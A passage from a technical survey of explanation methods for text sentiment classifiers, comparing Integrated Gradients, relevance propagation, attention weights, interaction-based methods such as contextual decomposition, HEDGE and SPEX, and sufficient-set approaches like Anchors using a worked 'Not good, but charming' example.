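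The scores add up to −1, the output for the complete review minus the output at the baseline. Integrated Gradients always has this property, called completeness, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in output. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and completeness lets users check whether they have used enough. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise users to check it. In the example, their summation formula gives a total of −1.15 with 20 steps and −1.01 with 300, so 20 steps are too few.

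Integrated Gradients matches the Shapley values here because f is a sum of products, none of which contains the same variable twice. For any such function, both methods divide each product equally among its words. If the interaction were −3ng² instead of −3ng, the eight log-odds would be the same, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, and so would the Shapley values and leave-one-out scores. But Integrated Gradients would give "good" zero and "not" −2, and the plain gradient for "good" would be −4 rather than −1. Gradient methods depend on what the network computes for values between "absent" and "present", which don't correspond to any text.

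Sundararajan and colleagues give another example, the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change to x₁, which is smaller than x₂ all along the path, while the Shapley method attributes half to each variable. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

They justify Integrated Gradients with axioms. Every method that integrates gradients along a fixed path satisfies completeness, gives zero to variables that have no effect, and gives the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function. Integrated Gradients uses the straight line, the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. They note, however, that methods that average over several paths can meet the same conditions, as Shapley's does. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*,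 Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from four other sets of axioms. As with Shapley values, how persuasive the proof is depends on whether one accepts the axioms.

### Baselines and paths for word vectors

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that sets every word vector to zero. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents no importance, even though it corresponds to no valid text. They also recommend a baseline for which the model's score is near zero. For a sentiment classifier, this should mean log-odds near zero, not a probability near zero. If the classifier gave the all-zero baseline log-odds of +1, the scores for the running example would have to add up to −2, and part of that total would come from the baseline's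 positive score rather than from the review.

The path is also a problem, because the point halfway between the zero vector and the vector for "good" is not the vector of any word, and the classifier was not trained on anything like it. Broken sentences raise the same objection. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight line with a path through real words. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that the sentences along such a path can differ in meaning from the original, because every word changes at once. Its method changes one word at a time and keeps the others fixed. Where possible, it uses the mask symbol as the baseline, because models such as BERT learned to handle that symbol in training.

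Moving one word at a time changes the scores as well as the path. With "not" in place throughout, the slope for "good" in the example is always −1, so "good" scores −1 instead of +0.5. In general, the slopes along such a path add up to the model's output for the complete text minus its output with that one word masked. Apart from any rescaling, a word's total score is therefore a leave-one-out score with a mask symbol, which doesn't require gradients. The scores for different words also no longer add up to the change in the output.

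*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) uses another curved path whose points lie close to real words. It reports better results than existing methods on almost all its measures for sentiment classification and question answering. Two of those measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, track how the model's output changes when the highest-scoring words are removed and when only those words are kept. Pham and colleagues found that such tests can favour methods that alter text in the same way the tests do. They are therefore a poor way to choose between an explanation that measures the effect of removing each word and one that divides the whole score among the words.

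### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, then divides their shares among the next layer, and so on down to the words. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, use this rule to pass relevance from an upper neuron j to a lower neuron i:

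$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij} + \dfrac{\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j) + \delta\, b_j}{N}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\; R_j$$

The upper neuron's value zⱼ is the sum of the contributions zᵢwᵢⱼ from N lower neurons plus a constant bⱼ, and Rⱼ is its relevance. The small number ε, here 0.001, prevents division by zero. Without the constant, each lower neuron receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. If two neurons contribute +3 and −1 to an upper neuron with a value of 2 and a relevance of 1, they receive 1.5 and −0.5. Setting δ to 1 spreads the constant's share over the lower neurons, so total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, while setting it to 0 drops that share. Arras and colleagues normally use 0, which did slightly better in their tests but gives up exact completeness.

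Their network was an LSTM, a recurrent network that also multiplies signals together. In each multiplication, a gate with a value between 0 and 1 controls how much of a source signal passes through. Arras and colleagues give all the product's relevance to the source and none to the gate, because the gate has already affected the size of the product and therefore how much relevance the product receives.

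This rule can make the scores depend on how a network is built. Suppose one network computes −3ng with "not" as the gate and "good" as the source, and another does the reverse. Both have the same log-odds for every version of the review:

| Method | "not" | "good" | "charming" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, leave-one-out | −4 | −1 | +1 | −4 |
| Integrated Gradients, Shapley value | −2.5 | +0.5 | +1 | −1 |
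| Relevance propagation, "not" as gate | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Relevance propagation, "good" as gate | −4 | +2 | +1 | −1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues regard this dependence as a basic flaw and construct two equivalent networks for which relevance propagation gives different scores. Their objection is strong if the explanation should describe how the classifier responds to words, but weaker if it should describe the computation inside the network, because the two networks compute the interaction differently.

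Arras and colleagues compared relevance propagation with squared gradients on an LSTM that predicts the Stanford treebank's five sentiment labels. The LSTM classified 46.3% of the test sentences correctly, or 82.9% with only two labels and no neutral sentences. For the label "very negative", squared gradients gave a high score to "thrilling" in a sentence that calls a film less thrilling than it should be, while relevance propagation treated the word as evidence against the label. Across the test set, the words with the highest squared gradients for "very positive" included "broken-down" and "lackadaisical". The top words for relevance propagation included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", but also "wall".

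They then deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences by setting the words' vectors to zero. In sentences that the network had classified correctly, deleting the words with the highest relevance lowered accuracy fastest. In misclassified sentences, deleting the words with the lowest relevance raised accuracy fastest, while deleting those with the lowest squared gradients worked worse than deleting words at random. This is unsurprising because a squared gradient cannot be negative, so the lowest scores go to words that hardly affect the output rather than to words that count against the correct label. The experiment shows that signs matter, but gradient times input, which is also signed, would have been a harder comparison for relevance propagation.

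### Attention weights

Many networks already compute attention weights when they make a prediction, so using the weights as an explanation takes almost no extra computation. The dispute about this practice started with recurrent classifiers that turn each word and its context into a vector, give each vector a weight, and predict the label from the weighted sum. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so they cannot show whether a word counted for or against a label. A high weight on the vector for "good" also does not show that this word alone mattered, because the vector may contain information about a nearby "not".

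Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should rank words much as other measures of importance do. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For an LSTM on the Stanford treebank, the average τ between attention and gradients was about 0.4, so the two put roughly 70% of word pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. The average between attention and leave-one-out was about 0.33, and on IMDB the two averages were 0.37 and 0.30. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to 0.69 on the treebank and about 0.65 on IMDB. The low agreement in the LSTM is therefore probably due in large part to the way it mixes information from different words.

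Jain and Wallace also argued that if attention explains a prediction, different attention weights should lead to a different prediction. In one negative film review, the network put much of its attention on "waste" and gave a 1% probability of "positive". They kept the rest of the network fixed, searched for very different weights that gave the same probability, and found a set concentrated on "was". They concluded that highlighting "waste" is misleading, since "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

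Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the evidence on rankings but reject the conclusion that Jain and Wallace draw from the alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its others, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each review. An average IMDB review has 179 words or symbols and the prediction is a single number, so other weights that give the same number are easy to find. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

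They first tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all. With equal weights for every word, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.831 to 0.822 on the treebank and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. If a network does almost as well with equal weights, shuffling the weights should have little effect, so the shuffling result provides little evidence about attention where a network does rely on it.

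Another test used the LSTM's attention weights in a simple network that processes each word without its context. On IMDB, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.905 with the LSTM's weights. The LSTM's attention weights therefore emphasized words useful for judging sentiment. On the treebank, the scores were 0.812, 0.817 and 0.824, but differences this small could be due to chance with 1,725 test sentences.

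Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained whole networks to copy the original predictions while making their attention as different as possible. This was harder than choosing weights separately for each review, but it worked. One such network matched the original's F1 score on IMDB with attention weights almost as far from the original ones as possible. The simple network's F1 score was only 0.700 when it was given these weights. They take this as evidence that ordinary attention captures something meaningful that the alternative weights lack. But it also means that a network can classify reviews well while its attention is on words that are poor evidence of sentiment, and this would not be apparent from its accuracy. Wiegreffe and Pinter say the result should concern anyone seeking one true, faithful explanation in attention weights.

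Attention thus remained a rough guide to what a network uses and could be wrong about a particular prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a similar view in *Is Attention Interpretable?* by changing the attention weights in trained text classifiers. Changing high weights sometimes had a large effect on the prediction, but gradient-based rankings often predicted the effects better than the attention weights did. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports a more practical challenge from Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers care whether attention is faithful when other methods for scoring inputs already exist.

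In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) use attention as one input to an explanation method. They multiply attention weights by their gradients and compute Shapley values from the products instead of from new runs of the model. They discard negative gradients, so the scores leave out evidence against the label. In their simplest version, the value of a group of words is the sum of the words' separate products, so each word's Shapley value is its own product and the Shapley calculation adds nothing.

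### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Transformers, the networks behind BERT and current language models, have many layers of attention. Attention rollout combines the attention weights from every layer into one score per word. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* compares rollout with Integrated Gradients and SHAP on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using SST-2. Integrated Gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Rollout often gave high scores to punctuation and the marker the model puts at the start of every text. SHAP found some relevant words, but its scores were noisy and changed with the settings. The study recommends Integrated Gradients for practical work.

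These judgements were made by eye, and the study reports no deletion test or numerical scores. It counts an explanation as faithful if the marked words "plausibly influence" the prediction. This criterion is close to plausibility, which the LIME-LLM experiment measured with numerical scores. The comparison of stability is also uneven, because Kernel SHAP normally samples versions of the text, while Integrated Gradients involves no random sampling and should give the same result each time it is run on the same sentence.

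*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) measures how words affect the model. The method starts with the vector that represents the answer word at the model's output and carries it backward through the layers, using the attention weights and other values stored during the original run. A word's attribution score is the product of its input vector and the vector that arrives at its position. This takes one forward and one backward pass. The method resembles relevance propagation, except that it gives gates half of the credit instead of none. In the running example, splitting the −3 equally between "not" and "good" would give them scores of −2.5 and +0.5, the same as Integrated Gradients.

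The researchers tested it on IMDB with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from 2024. They set the vectors of the highest-scoring words to zero and measured the probability of the correct answer, then did the reverse and kept only those words. The figures summarise the results over different numbers of words:

| Method | Top words removed (lower is better) | Only top words kept (higher is better) | Difference |
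|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 84.4 | 85.9 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 84.5 | 84.6 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 82.7 | 84.3 | 1.7 |
| Attention rollout | 85.3 | 92.5 | 7.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 81.3 | 92.4 | 11.1 |
| Last-layer attention | 79.7 | 91.6 | 11.9 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 69.3 | 99.5 | 30.2 |

Plain gradients were no better than a random order. Integrated Gradients beat rollout, which agrees with the DistilBERT study, but it did not beat the attention weights of the last layer alone. Rollout's odd-looking highlights are therefore not a good reason to dismiss attention in general. The high figures for random removal suggest that these reviews contain a lot of redundant evidence, which makes it difficult to score words by their effect when the text is almost intact.

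Jantsch and colleagues report the same ordering on several other language models. The new method's lead is large, but its designers ran the comparison themselves. Texts with zeroed vectors are also as unnatural as texts with deleted words. The designers checked the method against a different kind of intervention inside the model, but on a grammatical task rather than sentiment. They warn that it ignores some joint effects between components and may be less faithful where those effects are strong, which could matter for phrases like "not good". Its scores do not satisfy completeness either.

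Layer-wise Target Propagation explains a logit, the raw score that a model gives an answer before converting all the scores into probabilities. Poché and colleagues' library also explains logits by default, because the conversion makes each answer's probability depend on the scores of all the others. But a word that raises the "positive" and "negative" logits by the same amount gets a high score in an explanation of the "positive" logit, although it favours neither label. Explaining the difference between the two logits, which is the log-odds of "positive" against "negative", avoids this.

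## Negation, phrases and sets of words that settle the label

One score per word leaves out how the words combine. A linear classifier with weights of −2.5 for "not", +0.5 for "good" and +1 for "charming" would have the same Shapley values for "Not good, but charming" as the classifier in the example. But deleting "not" would raise the linear classifier's log-odds by only 2.5, whereas it raises the log-odds of the classifier in the example by 4.

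The difference comes from the interaction between "not" and "good". For two words or phrases A and B, the interaction is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting their separate effects:

$$I_S(A,B) = s(S \cup A \cup B) - s(S \cup A) - s(S \cup B) + s(S)$$

S is the set of other words that remain in the text. When S is empty or contains only "charming", the interaction between "not" and "good" is −2 − (−1) − 2 + 0 = −3. The Shapley calculation splits this evenly, so "not" gets −1 for its own effect and −1.5 for the interaction, while "good" gets +2 and −1.5. A reader who sees only each word's total cannot recover these two parts.

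The size of an interaction depends on whether it is measured in probabilities or log-odds. In probabilities, "not" and "good" have an interaction of −0.53 without "charming" and −0.45 with it. "Good" and "charming" have no interaction in log-odds, but in probabilities they have one of −0.16 because probabilities level off near 100%. Some methods work with probabilities, so part of the interaction they report can come from this levelling off.

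### "Very", "but" and sarcasm

Intensifiers fit the same formula. If "very" has no effect alone, "good" scores +2 and "very good" scores +3, the interaction is +1. "Not very good" can also contain a three-word interaction, which is what remains of its score after subtracting the single effects and all the pair interactions. If "not" and "very" do not interact as a pair, those add up to −1 + 0 + 2 − 3 + 1 = −1. A classifier that gives "not very good" −1 therefore has no three-word interaction, and it scores the phrase as milder than "not good", which gets −2. If it gives the phrase −3 instead, the three-word interaction is −2 and "very" makes the criticism harsher.

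For "but", the natural units are the two halves of the sentence. "Not good" scores −2, "charming" scores +1 and the whole review scores −1, so the interaction is zero. The classifier handles the negation but adds the two halves as if "but" were "and". A classifier that gave the second half more weight might score the review +1, with an interaction of +2. The zero interaction explains the arguably wrong label more usefully than three word scores would, because it shows a developer which construction the classifier has not learned.

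Sarcasm is harder. If "great" scores +2, "another sequel" scores 0 and "Great, another sequel" scores −1, the interaction is −3, the same as for "not good". The classifier could produce this interaction because it has learned something about sarcasm or only something about sequels. In Pang and colleagues' example "How could anyone sit through this movie?", the hostility depends on most of the sentence, so there may be no pair of words with a large interaction. A classifier that misses the sarcasm should have no such interaction. The experiments below cover negation and contrast but not sarcasm.

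### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, score a phrase by following it through an LSTM. Their method, contextual decomposition, splits every vector inside the network into a part β that comes only from the phrase and a part γ that involves other words. When the network multiplies two signals, the product expands into four terms:

$$(\beta_1+\gamma_1)(\beta_2+\gamma_2) = \beta_1\beta_2 + \beta_1\gamma_2 + \gamma_1\beta_2 + \gamma_1\gamma_2$$

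Only β₁β₂ and products of the phrase with one of the network's constants count toward the phrase. At the output, the β part gives the phrase's score. In the running example, the term −3ng involves "not", so the phrase "good" gets only its own +2. The phrase "not good" contains both words and gets −1 + 2 − 3 = −2. Subtracting the two word scores from −2 gives −3 again.

An LSTM also passes sums through S-shaped functions such as tanh, and there the split is a matter of choice. For a sum of two contributions, y₁ from the phrase and y₂ from elsewhere, the method gives the phrase

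$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

which is the Shapley average over the two orders.

Murdoch and colleagues trained an LSTM on the two-label Stanford treebank, where it reached 87.2% accuracy, and another on Yelp reviews. They used the treebank's phrase labels to find negations such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting", and computed the interaction between the negation word and the rest of the phrase. Negations that make a phrase positive had clearly different values from those that make it negative, and both groups lay at the outer edges of the range for all interactions. With leave-one-out, the two groups overlapped around zero. The clear separation in the interaction values is good evidence that the LSTM had learned how negation combines with the rest of a phrase, not just a negative weight for "not".

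They also looked for reviews in which a phrase one third to two thirds as long as the review has the opposite label to the whole. One such review says that it is easy to love an actress but that her choices get harder to understand. They measured how well each method separated the positive from the negative phrases, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition got 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58 and Integrated Gradients 0.33. Integrated Gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases.

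Murdoch and colleagues tested whether a method recovers the sentiment a phrase has alone, which most of the methods competing with contextual decomposition are not designed to measure. Their comparison is therefore weaker evidence against the older methods than it appears. In "used to be my favorite", the older methods mark "favorite" as neutral or negative, while contextual decomposition marks "my favorite" as strongly positive. Both can be correct, because a word's sentiment can change with context, as "good" does after "not".

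### From words to a hierarchy

A sentence of 20 words contains 210 stretches of consecutive words, which is too many to show a user, so Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) build a tree in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*. Their method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), scores every word and selects the highest-scoring ones. It then tries adding one neighbouring word to each selected group, ranks the enlarged groups by how much their score rises, and continues until it has selected every word. For the label "negative" in the running example, ignoring "but", it would start from "not" with log-odds of −1, add "good" to reach −2, then add "charming" to return to −1.

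The ranking subtracts the original group's score from the enlarged group's score, but doesn't subtract the new word's own score. A strong word can therefore join a group early even if it interacts little or not at all with the words already there. The tree still shows phrases in a sensible order.

On the treebank, the phrases with the highest average scores look right, such as "bleak and desperate" and "ultimately a pointless endeavour" for the negative label. Singh and colleagues also use the tree to examine an error. An LSTM correctly scores "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative, and makes a mistake only when the two parts are combined. They conclude that the LSTM has learned a wrong positive interaction between the two parts. A list of word scores would not have located the error, but one example doesn't show how often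 the tree can locate errors.

### Averaging over other contexts

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, found that the words outside a phrase still affect its score in contextual decomposition. Under the tanh formula, a phrase that contributes 1 gets a score of 0.76 if other words contribute nothing, but 0.40 if they contribute 2, because the function has then nearly levelled off. ACD handles such functions differently but has a similar problem when it divides up the network's constants. The subtraction that defines an interaction requires a score for each part alone, so the influence of other words makes the result harder to interpret. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) likewise notes that the decomposition is an approximation and can misallocate credit between a phrase and its interactions.

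Their alternative, sampling and occlusion, keeps the phrase fixed and varies the words around it:

$$\varphi(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[s(p, c_k) - s(\text{padding}, c_k)\big]$$

Each context cₖ comes from a language model trained on the same reviews. The method replaces up to ten neighbouring words, scores the text with the phrase and with padding in its place, and averages the difference over 20 samples. Input marginalization instead replaces the word under examination and leaves the context unchanged. Jin and colleagues also use sampled contexts in contextual decomposition, averaging its split over them.

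They compared word scores with the weights of a linear bag-of-words model, and phrase scores with the ratings people had given those phrases in the treebank. The classifiers had not seen the phrase ratings in training. The correlations on SST-2 were:

| Method | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases | BERT, words | BERT, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding replaces the phrase | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
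| Classifier sees only the phrase | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients with SHAP | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| ACD | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Contextual decomposition with sampling | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

On the LSTM, running the classifier on the phrase alone (second row) did better than contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues designed for that kind of network. For phrases, it also did as well as sampling and occlusion, which has a clear advantage only on BERT.

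Both evaluation standards also favour averaging across contexts, because a word's weight in a linear model describes its effect across all reviews, and people rated the treebank's phrases without the rest of the sentence. Sampling and occlusion also measures a phrase's general effect. If "not" preceded "good" in 5% of the sampled contexts, "good" would score 2 − 3 × 0.05 = 1.85, regardless of whether "not" precedes it in the review being explained. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they treat hierarchical explanation as a global problem. The choice of phrases makes the result local, since the interaction appears when "not good" scores much lower than the scores of "not" and "good" added together.

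### Splitting where the interaction is weakest

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduces HEDGE, which works in the opposite direction to ACD. HEDGE starts with the whole text, computes the interaction between the two sides of every possible cut, and cuts where the interaction is weakest. It then makes the next cut at the weakest point in any of the resulting pieces, and repeats this until only single words remain. HEDGE averages each interaction over the possible combinations of neighbouring pieces, weighted as in a Shapley value, and replaces missing words with padding.

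HEDGE measures interactions in the probability of the predicted label. In the running example, the interaction between "not" and "good, but charming" is 0.45, and the interaction between "not good" and "charming" is 0.08. HEDGE therefore separates "charming" first and keeps "not good" together. However, the published formula selects the lowest value, not the value closest to zero. "Superb" and "wonderful" can each settle the label alone, so their interaction in the probability of "positive" is strongly negative, and the formula would treat it as very weak.

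HEDGE scores a piece by running the classifier on that piece alone and subtracting the output for the highest-scoring other label from the output for the predicted one. Chen and colleagues tested the word scores by deleting the top 20% of words and measuring the drop in the probability of the predicted label. On SST-2 with BERT, the drop was 0.479 with HEDGE, 0.464 with leave-one-out, 0.462 with sampled Shapley values and 0.134 with LIME. On IMDB, the drops were 0.411, 0.335, 0.355 and 0.060, in the same order. HEDGE also came first on an LSTM and on a convolutional network, which detects short word patterns, though often by a small margin. When fewer words were deleted, leave-one-out sometimes did better, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its resemblance to the test.

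These results support the scoring rule, but they are weak evidence about the tree because the test uses only its lowest level. A second test scatters the words of the highest-scoring phrase at random through the sentence. This lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.124 on SST-2 with BERT and by 0.020 with the LSTM, where scattering ACD's phrases lowered it by 0.015. Scattering any phrase damages a sentence, and Chen and colleagues give no figure for randomly chosen phrases, so it is hard to know how much of the 0.124 reflects a real interaction.

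HEDGE's explanations of one positive review show two models combining the same words differently. BERT labels the review correctly, and its explanation keeps "not a bad" together. The LSTM gets the label wrong, and its explanation shows no interaction between "not" and "bad" and treats "bad" as negative.

HEDGE cuts a text into consecutive pieces, so, as *PE* (2024) points out, it cannot report an interaction between words that are not adjacent. It could not pair a "not" at the start of a sentence with an adjective at the end without including everything between them.

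### Interactions in long reviews

A review of 300 words contains 44,850 pairs of words and about 4.5 million triples, so testing every combination is impractical. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid this by assuming that only a few combinations matter. They use a Fourier transform, which rewrites the classifier's output for every version of the text as a sum of terms, one for each group of words T:

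$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

S is the set of words kept, and a term changes sign whenever one word in its group is added or removed. For "Not good, but charming", five of the eight terms are nonzero: 0.25 for the empty group, 1.25 for "not", −0.25 for "good", −0.5 for "charming" and −0.75 for "not" with "good". For the complete review, the single-word terms change sign and the pair's term does not, so the sum is 0.25 − 1.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 − 0.75 = −1. Multiplying the single-word terms by −2 gives the linear fit at p = 1/2 (−2.5, +0.5 and +1), and multiplying the pair's term by 4 gives the interaction of −3.

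SPEX finds the large terms without listing all the groups. It chooses families of masked texts whose results combine many terms into a limited number of sums. If large terms are rare, some sums contain only one large term. To identify the words in that term, SPEX swaps "kept" and "masked" for selected words throughout the family. Swapping "not" reverses the sign of the "not good" term, while swapping "charming" does not change it. An error-correcting code, like those used to recover messages from noisy channels, determines which words to swap together, so the number of swaps grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

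Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods give positive scores to "never" and "fails". The score for "never" is defensible, since masking the word turns the classifier's output negative, but the scores do not explain why two negative words count as praise. SPEX reports the two words as a pair. Across three datasets, it predicted the models' outputs for randomly masked texts up to about 20% better than single-word methods. In the running example, the best linear fit explains 77% of the variation over the eight versions, and adding a term for the pair explains all of it.

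The method needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a text with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number by using a pattern in the interactions. When a group of words has a large term, the groups with one word fewer usually have large terms too. This held for more than 80% of the smaller groups in 20 sentiment texts, and it holds for "not good" in the example. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, learn such patterns well. ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked texts, trains the trees to predict its output, and calculates the Fourier terms from the trees without running the model again.

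On IMDB reviews of 256 to 512 words, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. It was only about three times faster overall because DistilBERT is small and fitting the trees takes time. It predicted DistilBERT's outputs better than a linear model fitted with the lasso, and its advantage grew with more runs as the linear model stopped improving. Interactions between words therefore matter in reviews of ordinary length, at least for this classifier.

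Random masking removes about half of the words, so the accuracy figures mostly describe how the classifier handles fragments. ProxySPEX also needs about 200 terms to keep its accuracy, far more than a reader can take in. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that going through interactions by hand is slow and that SPEX can fail when many combinations matter, as they might in a sarcastic review. SPEX's interactions agreed with human annotations on a question-answering dataset, but *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators marked only which passages were relevant, not which ones depend on one another. The paper also notes that researchers have tried SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

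### Sufficient and necessary sets

Instead of dividing up the score, an explanation can name words that settle the label. A set of words is sufficient for a label if every version of the text that keeps those words gets that label. It is necessary, in the sense used here, if deleting it from the text makes the classifier stop giving that label. Both can be read off the eight versions of the running example, whose label is "negative":

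| Set | Sufficient? | Log-odds after deleting it | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | no | +3 | yes |
| good | no | 0 | yes |
| charming | no | −2 | no |
| not, good | yes | +1 | yes |
| not, charming | no | +2 | yes |
| good, charming | no | −1 | no |

The word "not" is not sufficient by itself because the version with "not" and "charming" has log-odds of zero, which favors neither label. The smallest sufficient set is "not" and "good". Although "good" is a positive word, it belongs in the set because "not" and "good" together outweigh "charming".

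Deleting "good" makes the classifier undecided, but deleting "charming" as well brings the negative label back, so a larger deletion can undo the effect of a smaller one. A stricter definition would call a word necessary only if every version of the review labelled negative contains it, and only "not" meets that condition. In the review with "superb" and "wonderful", each word is sufficient and neither is necessary, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero.

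### Anchors

Checking every version of a long text is impossible, so Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces "every version" with "nearly all sampled versions". *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) describes an early form of the method. A set of words A from the text x is an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold τ:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(z \mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(z) = f(x)]\big] \ge \tau$$

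Here f gives the label, and D generates altered texts z that keep the words in A. Precision is the share of those texts with the original label. Anchors estimates precision from samples, so it requires only that precision meet the threshold with high probability. *MAnchors* (2025) explains that, among the sets that pass, Anchors selects the one with the greatest coverage, the share of texts to which the rule applies. The search starts from small sets, adds one word at a time and keeps the best few candidates at each step. It spends more samples on candidates that are hard to tell apart, which *GANchors* (2019) describes as a multi-armed bandit problem.

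*A Sea of Words* (2022) gives an example from restaurant reviews in which a set of four words has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. When all four are present, the positive label is nearly certain, and about one text in eight contains them. Such a rule is easier to understand than a list of weights, and *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) cites earlier research in which users preferred rule-based explanations.

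The result depends on D, much as LIME's weights depend on its neighbourhood. Suppose each word outside the anchor is kept with probability p. The anchor "not" fails only if "charming" is kept and "good" is removed, so its precision is 1 − p(1 − p). This is 0.75 at p = 1/2 and 0.91 at p = 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9, Anchors would need both "not" and "good" at p = 1/2 but could stop at "not" at p = 0.9. The shorter rule, which looks more general, passes only because texts that keep "charming" without "good" are rare in the sample. Even a precision near 1 does not guarantee the label for new reviews, because the altered texts all come from one review. For example, "Not only good but moving" contains both "not" and "good" but is positive.

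*A Sea of Words* proves that an idealised version of Anchors, which checks all candidates, gives meaningful explanations for simple if-then classifiers. But this method can leave out a word that the label depends on if the word occurs many times in the text. This is probably because the random changes nearly always leave some copies in place. If each copy has an even chance of being kept, at least one of five remains 97% of the time, so fixing the word in place barely raises the precision.

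### Models that select their words first

Anchors searches for a sufficient set after the prediction, but a classifier can also be designed to choose such a set before it predicts. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) jointly train a generator that selects fragments of the text and an encoder that predicts the sentiment from those fragments alone. Training rewards correct predictions and favours short, coherent selections, without needing examples of good explanations. They tested the model on reviews that rate several aspects of a product separately. Its selections matched passages that people had marked considerably better than an attention-based model's did.

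The encoder receives only the words the generator selects, so the explanation cannot omit a word the encoder used. But the generator reads the whole review. If it selected "charming" from the running example, the encoder would probably predict "positive", and the explanation would not show that the generator had passed over "not good". In principle, the generator could learn to signal the label through its choice, for instance by selecting a comma in positive reviews and a full stop in negative ones. The encoder would then be accurate, but its input would be useless as an explanation. Rewarding coherent fragments makes such a code less likely but doesn't exclude it. The approach also requires training a new model, so it cannot explain a classifier that is already in use.

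*Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Chen and Ji, 2020) adds word selection to existing types of network. During training, the masks learn which words matter for the task and reduce the information that reaches the classifier from the rest. Chen and Ji report better accuracy and interpretability for convolutional, LSTM and BERT classifiers on seven datasets. However, a word's importance for the task is closer to a global property than to an explanation of one review. If a mask treated "not" as generally unimportant, the classifier would be unable to recognise "not good".

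### Edits that change the label

Necessary sets lead to explanations of the form "the label would have been different if the text had said this instead". *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) uses a minimal edit of this kind as the explanation. In the running example, deleting "not" raises the log-odds to +3 and is the only one-word deletion that makes the label positive. Deleting "good" raises the log-odds only to zero. An edit may also replace words. "Not bad, but charming" reads better than "Good, but charming", but its label depends on how the classifier handles "not bad", which the eight versions don't show.

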